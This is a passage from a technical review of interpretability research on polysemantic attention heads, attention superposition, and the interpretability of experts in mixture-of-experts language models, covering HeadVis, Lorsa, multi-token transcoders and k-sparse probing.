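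The survey also showed that heads with the same name can do different things. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but most of the features of 5.1 respond only when at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. To test this, Kissane and colleagues took real examples of these longer matches and replaced one of the matching tokens with a random one. The average attention from 5.1 to the token it should copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the average from 5.5 was still 0.43.

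### How HeadVis examines a head

Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool for studying heads in larger models across ordinary text, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku (*HeadVis*, May 2026). For each head, the tool collects examples from a broad dataset and shows which tokens attend to which. These examples are harder to read than a neuron's, because a neuron has one activation per token while a head has a weight for every pair of tokens.

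Often the tokens alone do not explain why a head attends where it does. HeadVis therefore uses a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Suppose a dictionary approximates the residual stream at the attending position as $\sum_a f_a d_a$ and at the attended position as $\sum_b g_b d_b$, where $f_a$ and $g_b$ are feature strengths and the $d$ are feature directions. The attention score before scaling and softmax is then approximately

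$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, with further terms for biases and the dictionary's error. A similar sum describes what the OV circuit writes. The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. For instance, a head could attend to one kind of token only when a preferred kind is absent, and the terms for a single pair of positions would not show that.

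### Fuzzy induction

The tool's induction score averages a head's attention over literal repetitions in ordinary text. High-scoring heads in early layers mostly copy exact repetitions, but some in the middle layers follow a looser rule. In one poem, one of these middle-layer heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before.

The largest QK term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in literal induction, but the head matches sounds instead of tokens. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, places in a list, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

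"Induction" fairly describes what these heads do, but it leaves out what counts as a match. The induction score is also limited because it checks for repeated tokens, so a head that mostly matches rhymes could score low.

### Years, split words and line breaks

In earlier work on how Claude knows when to start a new line, Anthropic's researchers had identified a head in an early layer that helps compute the width of a line. On the broad dataset, the same head has three behaviours:

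| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Years, such as 1776 | "776" | "1" |
| Long words that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpretability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Line breaks | A line break | An earlier line break |

Different tokens can produce similar activations, so three patterns in the text might still be one operation inside the head. To check, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the queries, keys and outputs of the token pairs with the strongest outputs. Each of the three formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. PCA can also separate activations along directions that have no effect on attention. Luger and colleagues are still fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, because the clusters agree with the patterns in the text and the three behaviours cover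 most of the examples they examined.

Even after naming each behaviour, we don't know exactly when it occurs. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and three more digits, and the feature pairs suggest that the head handles all of them. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the dataset examples nor the feature pairs had revealed this limit, and its cause is unknown. From a description such as "joins the two parts of a year", we would wrongly expect the head to attend strongly for 1990.

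### Answer selection

Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. At the position where the model is about to answer, certain heads attend to the correct option, "1945", and copy its letter. The heads' QK circuit pairs features active when the model is about to answer with a "correct answer" feature at that option. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature at the correct option and added it to another, the model's answer changed. They warned that they had labelled heads by their roles on the prompts they studied, and that they expected the heads to have other roles too.

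HeadVis showed that the warning applies to a head that earlier work had linked to answer selection. None of the examples that activate this head most strongly in the broad dataset is a multiple-choice question. They include text in which the model classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. The head's activations do not form clusters, unlike those of the line-width head. In every example the researchers analysed, its OV circuit copies content from the attended position. Its QK circuit matches content that the model has marked as relevant with a position where that content is about to come up.

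Different features are active in each kind of text, so these could still be separate behaviours that follow a similar pattern. Luger and colleagues found that the key matrix $W_K$ maps features for other kinds of relevant content close to "correct answer", although these features point in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream. This can happen because a head reads only part of the stream. For example, the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but a head that reads only the first coordinate receives 1 from both. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

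Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head does one general job, which is to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they analysed only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The survey of GPT-2 would probably have counted a head like this as polysemantic, because its top features seem to have little in common, so some of the 130 heads may also have one general role that their ten features did not reveal.

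### Same-set suppression

The fourth head, in a middle layer, mostly attends between places, people and teams, but whether they belong together does not explain where it attends. It attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

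To test the opposite idea, they generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The figure expected by chance is 20%.

The head's geometry explains the result. Luger and colleagues compared each country's query vector with the key vectors of cities, after subtracting the averages over countries and over cities. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 for cities in the country and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

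Because of the softmax, suppressing four cities is enough to direct attention to the fifth. Suppose the four domestic cities each have a score of −3 and the foreign one has 0. If we ignore all other tokens, the foreign city receives 83% of the attention and each of the others about 4%. The researchers call this mechanism *same-set suppression*.

On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others contain only places from one region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that position from the name of a Zambian charity, so the residual stream at "a" contained relevant information that could not be inferred from the token itself.

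When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. The drop for Zambia fits same-set suppression, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests that something else also draws attention from "Ivory Coast". Luger and colleagues think suppression is only part of what the head does, even with places.

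The researchers chose these four heads as case studies, so they do not show how common each kind is. Other researchers can now look for more using the tool on the Neuronpedia website, which covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

### Polysemantic heads without superposition

A polysemantic neuron causes a problem for the rest of the network that a polysemantic head can avoid, because a head can write along many directions (up to 64 in GPT-2 small) and a neuron along only one.

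For example, a head could write to a two-dimensional space, with output $(2, 0)$ on years and $(0, 3)$ on split words. A later component that reads the first coordinate receives 2 for a year and 0 for a split word, so it responds only to years. If the head attends equally to a year and a split word, it outputs the average, $(1, 1.5)$. Both signals are half as strong, but later components can still tell them apart.

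A neuron could respond to both years and split words and write along $(0.6, 0.8)$. With an activation of 2, it would add $(1.2, 1.6)$ in either case, so its output alone would not give later components enough information to distinguish a year from a split word. A second neuron could resolve the ambiguity, for example one that responds to years and line breaks. But the network would then represent years by a combination of neurons that also help represent other things, which is superposition.

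Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition. Having room for separate outputs doesn't guarantee that a head uses it. A two-dimensional head with three behaviours, for instance, would have to overlap their directions. The line-width head has only three behaviours and many dimensions, but the researchers have not determined whether its behaviours overlap with each other or with those of other heads. (Spreading an operation over several heads is a separate possibility.)

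Separate output directions also don't prevent the "keep in bay" bug that Elhage and colleagues found, because the OV circuit receives the same input, "keep", for both phrases. The line-width head attends to a different kind of token for each behaviour, so its OV circuit can produce different outputs.

### Splitting a head into singular directions

If a head's functions occupy separate directions, it may be possible to find them in its weights. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tried this with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

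$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

The vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$th term. Each term pairs one direction at the attending position with one at the attended position. The decomposition uses only the product of the two matrices, so the arbitrary choice of query and key coordinates doesn't affect it.

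Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while shrinking as many masks as possible. On the name task, about 9% of the directions were enough to match the original model's prediction 77% of the time. On a task about comparing years, they kept about 5% of the directions, which matched the original prediction only 33% of the time.

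In head 9.6, one of the name movers, they described three QK directions:

| Direction | Proposed function | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attends to the first token of the text | 0.53 |
| 7 | Separates names from actions | 0.64 |
| 28 | Attends to names, especially at first mention | 0.97 |

On direction 7, names had an average score of +3.52 and verbs such as "went" and "gave" −4.44. On direction 28, "Kevin" scored 5.22 at first mention and 2.07 at the second. But "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than some names, so the direction's label is only approximate.

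The three directions respond to different things, but they are weaker evidence of separate functions than the line-width head's behaviours. Ahmad and colleagues studied the directions on prompts from the name task, so the results don't show what the head does on other text. Directions 7 and 28 both raise attention to names in that task and could be two parts of a single operation.

Their evidence from interventions is better for OV directions. In sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", the model has to choose between "he" and "she". The researchers found directions in several heads whose activity depends on the person's gender, and replaced each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. In sentences about men, this switched 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she". In sentences about women, it switched only 4.7% of the "she" predictions, and switching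 them all required a change five times as large.

A direction in head 11.7 shows why reading the weights isn't enough. It points towards words such as "herself" and "her", and has a very large singular value of 22.07. But its average activation was nearly the same for men (0.755) and women (0.774), so it carries almost no information about which pronoun is right.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal reason to expect singular directions to match functions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) gave a reason for some cases in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend when one feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. The head learned a single large singular value, with $u_1$ pointing along the first feature and $v_1$ along the second.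 They proved that this alignment is exact for one pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little.

With twenty pairs, each with a different target strength, every pair still lined up with its own singular vectors, because training made the relevant features nearly perpendicular. Nobody can observe the true features of a real model directly, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of this alignment, that a few singular directions should account for each attention score. They found evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

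The differences in strength matter. Suppose a head matches $x_1$ with $y_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_2$, equally strongly, where the two $x$ directions are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the two $y$ directions. Then

$$x_1y_1^\top + x_2y_2^\top = \frac{(x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)^\top}{2} + \frac{(x_1-x_2)(y_1-y_2)^\top}{2}$$

Both sides are valid singular value decompositions of the same matrix, but only the left side separates the two functions. The weights alone provide no basis for choosing the left side over the right.

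A singular direction can also be too small a unit. The OV circuit of an induction head has to write "sat" after attending to "sat" and "board" after attending to "board". A single term always writes along the same direction, so copying many tokens takes many terms, even though copying is one function. Luger and colleagues raise the same objection to current methods for learning features of attention layers, which also give each feature a single output direction. They suspect some functions, perhaps including answer selection, need many dimensions at once.

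They propose dividing polysemantic heads by behaviour instead. For the line-width head, this would mean finding weights for three smaller heads, one each for years, split words and line breaks, and checking that the three together reproduce the original head's output. They have not yet done this.

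## Attention features that may be spread over several heads

Splitting the line-width head into three smaller heads will work only if that head carries out each of its behaviours alone. A behaviour might depend on several heads in the same layer. The *attention superposition* hypothesis is that several heads in a layer jointly carry out some operations, and each of those heads also takes part in others. An operation is a rule for which positions attend to which and what information moves between them.

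The hypothesis extends superposition from neurons to heads. A layer of GPT-2 small has only twelve heads, but processing ordinary text might require hundreds of different operations, most of them rarely needed. If each operation were spread over several heads, someone who examined one head would see fragments of many operations. That would help explain why so few heads in GPT-2 small appear to perform only one operation, but they would also appear this way if each head performed several complete operations by itself.

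### Five operations in two heads

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built a toy model of the idea, which they described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They generated five artificial operations, each with an attention pattern $a^k$ and an OV matrix $V^k$, both highly sparse. The target is the output of five separate heads, one for each operation, followed by a ReLU. The model has to reproduce it with two heads. It learns a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns, and uses it to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices:

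$$A^h = \sum_k M_{hk}\, a^k, \qquad W^h = \sum_k M_{hk}\, V^k$$

Before the ReLU, the two heads together write

$$\sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W^h x_j = \sum_{k,l} (M^\top M)_{kl} \sum_j a^k_{ij}\, V^l x_j$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the five operations themselves. The other terms are interference, in which the tokens attended to by one operation pass through the OV matrix of another. The matrix $M^\top M$ has the same role as $W^\top W$ in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The five columns of the trained $M$, plotted as points in a plane, strongly resembled the geometry in that paper.

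To see how two heads can share five operations, take columns of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle at 72 degrees. If only operation 2 is attending to anything, the heads write these multiples of each OV matrix's output:

| OV matrix | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation 1 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Operation 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Operation 3 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Operation 4 | −0.25 | −0.56 | −0.81 |
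| Operation 5 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.81 |

The total contains operation 2 at full strength, along with interference from the other four. Looking at head 1 alone would be misleading because it writes three times as much of operation 1 as of operation 2, even though operation 1 is inactive.

The interference does little harm if the OV matrices are sparse, because the unwanted terms then mostly fall on different output coordinates, where the ReLU removes the negative ones. With dense OV matrices, every unwanted term affects every coordinate. Jermyn et al. tended not to find superposition in their experiments when the OV matrices were dense, which is consistent with this explanation.

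The toy model receives the five attention patterns ready-made and its heads can mix them with negative weights, whereas a real head has to compute its own pattern with a softmax, which allows only positive weights. The experiment therefore shows that sharing operations would be useful if heads could mix patterns freely, but not whether heads in a language model learn to share operations.

### An earlier toy model with a simpler solution

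Anthropic's first example of attention superposition turned out to be doubtful. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on rules about numbered tokens. Under two of these rules, if token 0 appeared earlier, the next token is 4 when the current token is 1, and 5 when the current token is 2. A single head that attends back to token 0 can't follow both rules, for the same reason that one head produces the "keep in bay" bug. When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

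Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a solution in which two heads follow a large number of these rules with zero loss. The first head attends to the current token and predicts what the rule for that token would give, whether or not token 0 has appeared. If token 0 is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added.

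Trained models divide the rules between the heads rather than separating the two jobs so neatly. But the task never required more heads than the model had, and the researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

Greenspan and Wynroe tried a different task in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. The answer depends on which two of the tokens 1 to 4 appear in the text, in either order. One of the model's two heads learned to attend to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other learned the reverse order. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which it does only when 2 is absent. It therefore raises the answers for every pair that includes 3 except 2 and 3. The second head attends to 4, which it does only when 1 is absent, so it raises the answers for every pair that includes 4 except 1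 and 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

Greenspan and Wynroe considered this an example of computation in superposition. They also found that one head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions, so the two heads were sharing work that either could have done alone. A commenter on the post concluded more generally from the Anthropic example that a computation that doesn't correspond to individual heads may just be an algorithm the researcher hasn't yet understood.

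### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a real language model in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025). They trained *multi-token transcoders*, which predict the output of an attention layer from the residual stream before it. Each feature $k$ has an encoder that computes its strength $f_k(x_j)$ at every position, a list of weights $\ell_{kh}$ for the layer's heads, and an output direction $d_k$. The prediction at position $i$, leaving out biases, is

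$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \ell_{kh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j)$$

The transcoder takes the attention patterns $A^h$ from the original model and learns only how to mix them for each feature. As in the toy model, the mixing weights can be negative.

The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its output changes sign once the negation appears.

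Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features needed several heads by training a second version in which each feature could use only one. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually had two to four times as many active features per token (L0). Its features were also harder to interpret, and much more often attended between tokens with no apparent relation.

Induction was closer to the traditional picture, in which individual heads have specific functions. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical weights over the heads. Sorting all the features by these weights also produced other meaningful groups, including one for a token's place in its sentence and one that probably helps predict delimiters.

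Jermyn and colleagues called the comparison a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. This kind of transcoder takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends where it does.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, let the replacement learn its own attention patterns. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of much simpler ones. Each computes a single number at every position and writes it along a single direction:

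$$z_i^u = \sum_j A^u_{ij}\,(w_v^u \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{u \in \mathrm{Top}K} z_i^u\, w_o^u$$

Here $w_v^u$ is the direction that unit $u$ reads and $w_o^u$ the direction that it writes. Only the $K$ units with the largest $z_i^u$ contribute at each position, and training minimizes the error in predicting the original layer's output. He and colleagues applied the method to every layer of two models:

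| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

Each unit reads and writes along one dimension through its OV circuit, but its QK circuit keeps the original head dimension, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, because accuracy fell sharply with smaller dimensions. To save parameters, groups of 64 or 128 units share a QK circuit, so the units in a group always attend to the same positions.

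The learned QK circuits are more than copies of the original ones. In one test, keeping the original QK weights fixed left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when training started from random weights.

In an automated test on Pythia, Lorsa units were about as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders. Across 24 comparisons, the units scored higher in six, scored lower in three and tied in 15.

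One unit in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you", for example at a second "thank" after an earlier "thank you". For each unit, He and colleagues estimated how much of its output came from each of the original heads. The "you" unit's output came almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7.

The paper gives two figures for how common such units are. In the main text, about 25% of units are spread over several heads. The appendix reports how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of each unit's output in Pythia. About half the units needed one head, about a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. By that count, about half the units are spread over several heads, and the 25% figure matches the share that need at least three. The share also depends on the cutoff, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as spread.

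Several of the same researchers also measured how many dimensions a layer's output effectively uses (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*). Attention outputs used about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs. The researchers suggest that attention superposition makes the heads' output spaces overlap. But two heads that each copy names, without sharing any operation, would also write to overlapping spaces. They also note that dictionary methods, including Lorsa, do not directly test superposition.

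### How a replacement can spread what the model does not

Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspect some operations are spread over several heads, but "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". Three of them, including Luger and Jermyn, had also worked on the multi-token transcoders. Their statement is compatible with the earlier results, because a trained replacement can divide up a layer's output differently from how the layer computes it.

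One possible reason is duplication. Suppose two induction heads independently copy "sat" and write along the same direction. A transcoder feature that can use several heads covers both copies, whereas the confined version needs two active features, so its L0 doubles even though each head performs the whole operation. The "you" unit may be an example, since He and colleagues found that heads 5.0 and 5.7 both perform induction.

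Mixing patterns can also isolate one function of a polysemantic head. Suppose head A attends between the parts of years and between the parts of split words, while head B attends only between the parts of split words. Subtracting B's pattern from A's leaves only the attention between the parts of years. A multi-token transcoder could therefore learn a year feature that uses both heads, although B has no role in processing years. If the feature used only head A, it could also attend between the parts of split words, which might explain some of the unrelated tokens that Jermyn and colleagues saw. Their transcoders did learn some similar subtractions, in features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

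The one-dimensional outputs also mean that the method has to divide copying into many units, although copying is arguably one operation. For example, He and colleagues list separate units for induction on surnames, on abbreviations and in Italian. Singular directions have the same problem.

Dividing one operation into several units affects any count of units. If two heads share one copying operation and Lorsa divides it into 500 of a layer's 1,000 active units, half of the units would appear to be spread over several heads, although only one operation is. In Llama, three Lorsa units respond to the first number in the prompt "36+62=": one if the number is between 27 and 43, one if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three conditions. The units could be three separate operations or pieces of a single operation that copies the number.

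Jermyn and colleagues found no natural size for the units. The sizes of their feature groups followed a smooth power law, whereas two distinct kinds of operation, narrow ones that write one direction and broad ones that copy many, should have produced many small groups and a few large ones. The researchers also had trouble reproducing attention patterns with one-dimensional QK features, and suspected that no reasonable number of such features would be enough.

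### What a confirmed example would have to show

Luger and colleagues would accept, as an example of a feature spread over several heads, a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku decide when to break a line do not qualify, because each is interpretable by itself even though together they implement something complex. Another kind of example would be an operation hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which seems to have a different, clear function when it is strongly active.

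Removing heads one at a time could help rule out duplication. If two heads duplicate an operation, removing one leaves a weaker but otherwise correct version. In the toy model's table, removing head 2 leaves operation 2 at 0.10 and operation 1 at 0.31, so the remaining output is mostly wrong. A researcher would need to measure the effect of each removal in the layer's own output, because later layers can compensate for a missing head. The test also requires a description of the operation precise enough to predict its output on new text, and evidence that the same heads take part in other operations.

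Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues come closer to these requirements in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They divided the weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple pieces that each read one direction and can write to all six heads of a layer. In the layer they studied most closely, no query or key piece was confined to a single head. They considered this only weak evidence of shared computation.

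Bushnaq and colleagues then examined how this layer attends to the previous token. Head 1 does this most, with about 60% of its attention there on average, but most other heads do it to some extent. One query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token, interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. When they ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Ablating any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on this attention.

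The heads mostly seem to read different information from those recent tokens, though the evidence is weak. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the layer may use several heads because together they can carry more information than one. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, so the heads involved have more than one behaviour.

Some pieces are less spread out. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems", which matches an earlier "it" or "there", is mainly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5 and almost nothing in the other heads.

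Whether the previous-token behaviour counts as attention superposition depends on the definition. It involves several heads that also do other things, but Bushnaq and colleagues use the term only when a layer spreads a set of computations over a smaller number of heads. It also doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' criterion, because head 1 is recognizable as a previous-token head without looking at the others.

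Here too, the heads could be duplicates. If several heads separately learned to attend to recent tokens by reading the same direction of the residual stream, the method could represent all their query weights as a single piece. Ablating that piece would disrupt all of those heads at once, even if they did not depend on one another.

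## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices show which tokens each expert processes. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. If the router sends related tokens to the same expert, people may be able to describe what that expert does even where they can't describe what its individual neurons do.

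Researchers have disagreed about what jobs experts might have. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers reported that text from different fields used clearly different experts, which suggests that experts specialize in subjects such as biology or programming. The OpenMoE paper found that routing depended on the token's identity and very little on its context, and the Mixtral paper found no obvious pattern by topic. These results suggest that experts instead process particular tokens or bits of syntax wherever they occur. Four studies from 2026 reached different answers, partly because they measured different things.

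### A toy model of experts

A layer that uses only a few of its experts for each token might need less superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by adding experts and a router to the earlier toy model of superposition. Each expert is a small version of that model, and the output is a weighted sum of the reconstructions from the experts the router picks. Every model had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. The dense model had all 20 dimensions in one network, and the others divided them among four, ten or twenty experts. The researchers measured how many features each model represented per dimension, where a value above 1 means superposition. The dense model had the highest value, and the value fell as the number of experts rose, because each feature shares dimensions only with other features in its own expert.

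The dense model also reconstructed the features more accurately than any of the others, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The reduction in superposition therefore came with a loss of accuracy.

Chaudhari and colleagues attributed the effect to sparse routing, in which only a small share of the experts is active. In this comparison, however, the active share stayed between 20% and 25% while the experts became smaller and more numerous. In another set of experiments, one expert was active out of one, two or three, and models with more experts again had less superposition. The active share fell in those experiments, but the total number of parameters also rose. The results are consistent with sparser routing reducing superposition, but they don't isolate its effect.

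They also don't show that neurons inside experts have single meanings. The hidden layer of each toy expert is linear, so it has no privileged basis, and the paper uses "monosemantic" to mean only that a feature has little overlap with others. Even in that sense, across 100 models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically when the router started from ordinary random weights.

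### Probing single neurons inside experts

Real language models have both the nonlinearity and a much richer set of features. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared the neurons of six mixture-of-experts models with those of six dense ones. It used 58 concepts from four groups: parts of speech, LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), program code, and simple properties of text such as containing a digit.

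Their method, *k-sparse probing*, tests how well a few neurons can detect a concept. For each neuron $j$ in an expert or a dense MLP, they computed the difference between its average activation on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it:

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept absent}]\,\big|$$

For values of $k$ from 1 to 64, they kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and trained a linear classifier on those alone. They measured each classifier's F1 on held-out tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). If a classifier using one neuron does as well as one using 64, the concept doesn't need to be spread over many neurons.

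At $k = 1$, the experts often came close to their best possible F1, while the dense models did much worse. This gap was larger than at any other $k$ and appeared in all four groups of concepts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters. Among the mixture-of-experts models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which activates a quarter.

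The test favours experts partly because it searches many more neurons in the mixture-of-experts model. For every concept, Herbst and colleagues trained probes on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model, then reported the best result. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts containing about 4.7 million neurons in total, while Qwen3-4B, a dense model in the study, has about 350,000 neurons across 36 layers. The larger search would be more likely to find a good single-neuron detector even if the neurons in both models were equally polysemantic.

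Chance can raise the best score further. The researchers started with 5,000 tokens per concept but, for each expert, used only the tokens the router sent to it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average expert would receive about 312 of these tokens, and only a quarter of them, about 78, were used for testing. The highest of 6,144 scores from such small samples will tend to be too high.

The filter can also raise the F1 score that a probe gets without using the neuron. Half of the original 5,000 tokens were positive, so a probe that always predicts "positive" would score 0.67. If the router sends an expert mostly positive tokens, so that 95% of the filtered sample is positive, the same probe would score 0.97. Herbst and colleagues acknowledged that the router acts as a first, coarse filter, but their comparison still counts the effect of that filtering as part of the neuron's score.

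A neuron can also score well while detecting only a small share of a concept's occurrences. If an expert receives 5% of all commas and one of its neurons identifies them perfectly, the neuron gets an F1 of 1 on the tokens its expert receives, even though other experts process the remaining 95%. A more demanding test would score the neuron on every token, counting its activation as zero when the router doesn't select its expert. This matters for ablation because removing the neuron would leave most commas unaffected.

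These problems all grow with the number of experts, so they could also produce some of the apparent benefit of sparser routing. In addition, a test that starts from a concept can find a neuron that detects it without showing what else the neuron responds to. The results show that some experts contain neurons that separate common concepts very well among the tokens those experts receive, but they are weaker evidence that most neurons in an expert have only one meaning.

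### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues argued that if an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it a coherent set of tokens, the whole expert should have a describable role. To find that role, they looked for text where the expert had the largest effect on the residual stream, measured by the length of what it writes:

$$g_e(x)\,\lVert E_e(x) \rVert_2$$

They ran about 2 million tokens through the model in sequences of 32 and, for each expert, ranked the sequences by the expert's highest value. A language model received 20 of the top 40 sequences, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then had to use the label to distinguish ten of the other top sequences from ten sequences where other experts were active.

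They labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most labels had an F1 above 0.8. In their three detailed case studies, all from OLMoE, they also compared the tokens an expert receives with the tokens it promotes. To do this, they sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's distribution over the clusters differed from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

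| Label, shortened | F1 of the label | What the router sends | Difference from average, tokens received | Difference from average, tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX expressions | 1.00 | Many kinds of token | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Predicts terms from role-playing games | 0.82 | Mostly common words such as "and" and "of" | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Names and places from non-Western cultures | 0.88 | Fragments of names and foreign words | 0.176 | 0.130 |

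The labels describe the first two experts' strongest outputs far better than they describe what the router sends them. After closer study, Herbst and colleagues described the expert labelled for names and places differently. It seems to respond to recurring letter patterns and promotes fragments that look similar, such as "ahi" after "iy", whatever the word refers to.

Both the label and the positive test examples came from an expert's top 40 sequences, out of roughly 62,500. An average OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, so a label could pass this test without describing most of the expert's activity. The strongest examples can be much clearer than the typical ones, a problem that also arose for neurons in image models and for the heads in GPT-2.

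Some labels failed even on the strongest examples, usually because they were too narrow. One expert responds where a verb is about to follow, as after "to" or a modal verb such as "can". It was labelled as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming" because several memorable examples contained words like "defeat" and "prevail". Every sequence the second model accepted was correct, but it accepted only one in ten of the true cases, for an F1 of 0.18.

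The researchers then tested whether labels predict an expert's effect on new text. For a label about fixed phrases, a test sentence might be "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should be active at the second "the" and promote "room". They wrote 20 such cases for each of 30 OLMoE experts and ranked all the experts in a layer by how much each directly raised the target word's logit. In most cases the labelled expert ranked among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert inactive 80% of the time.

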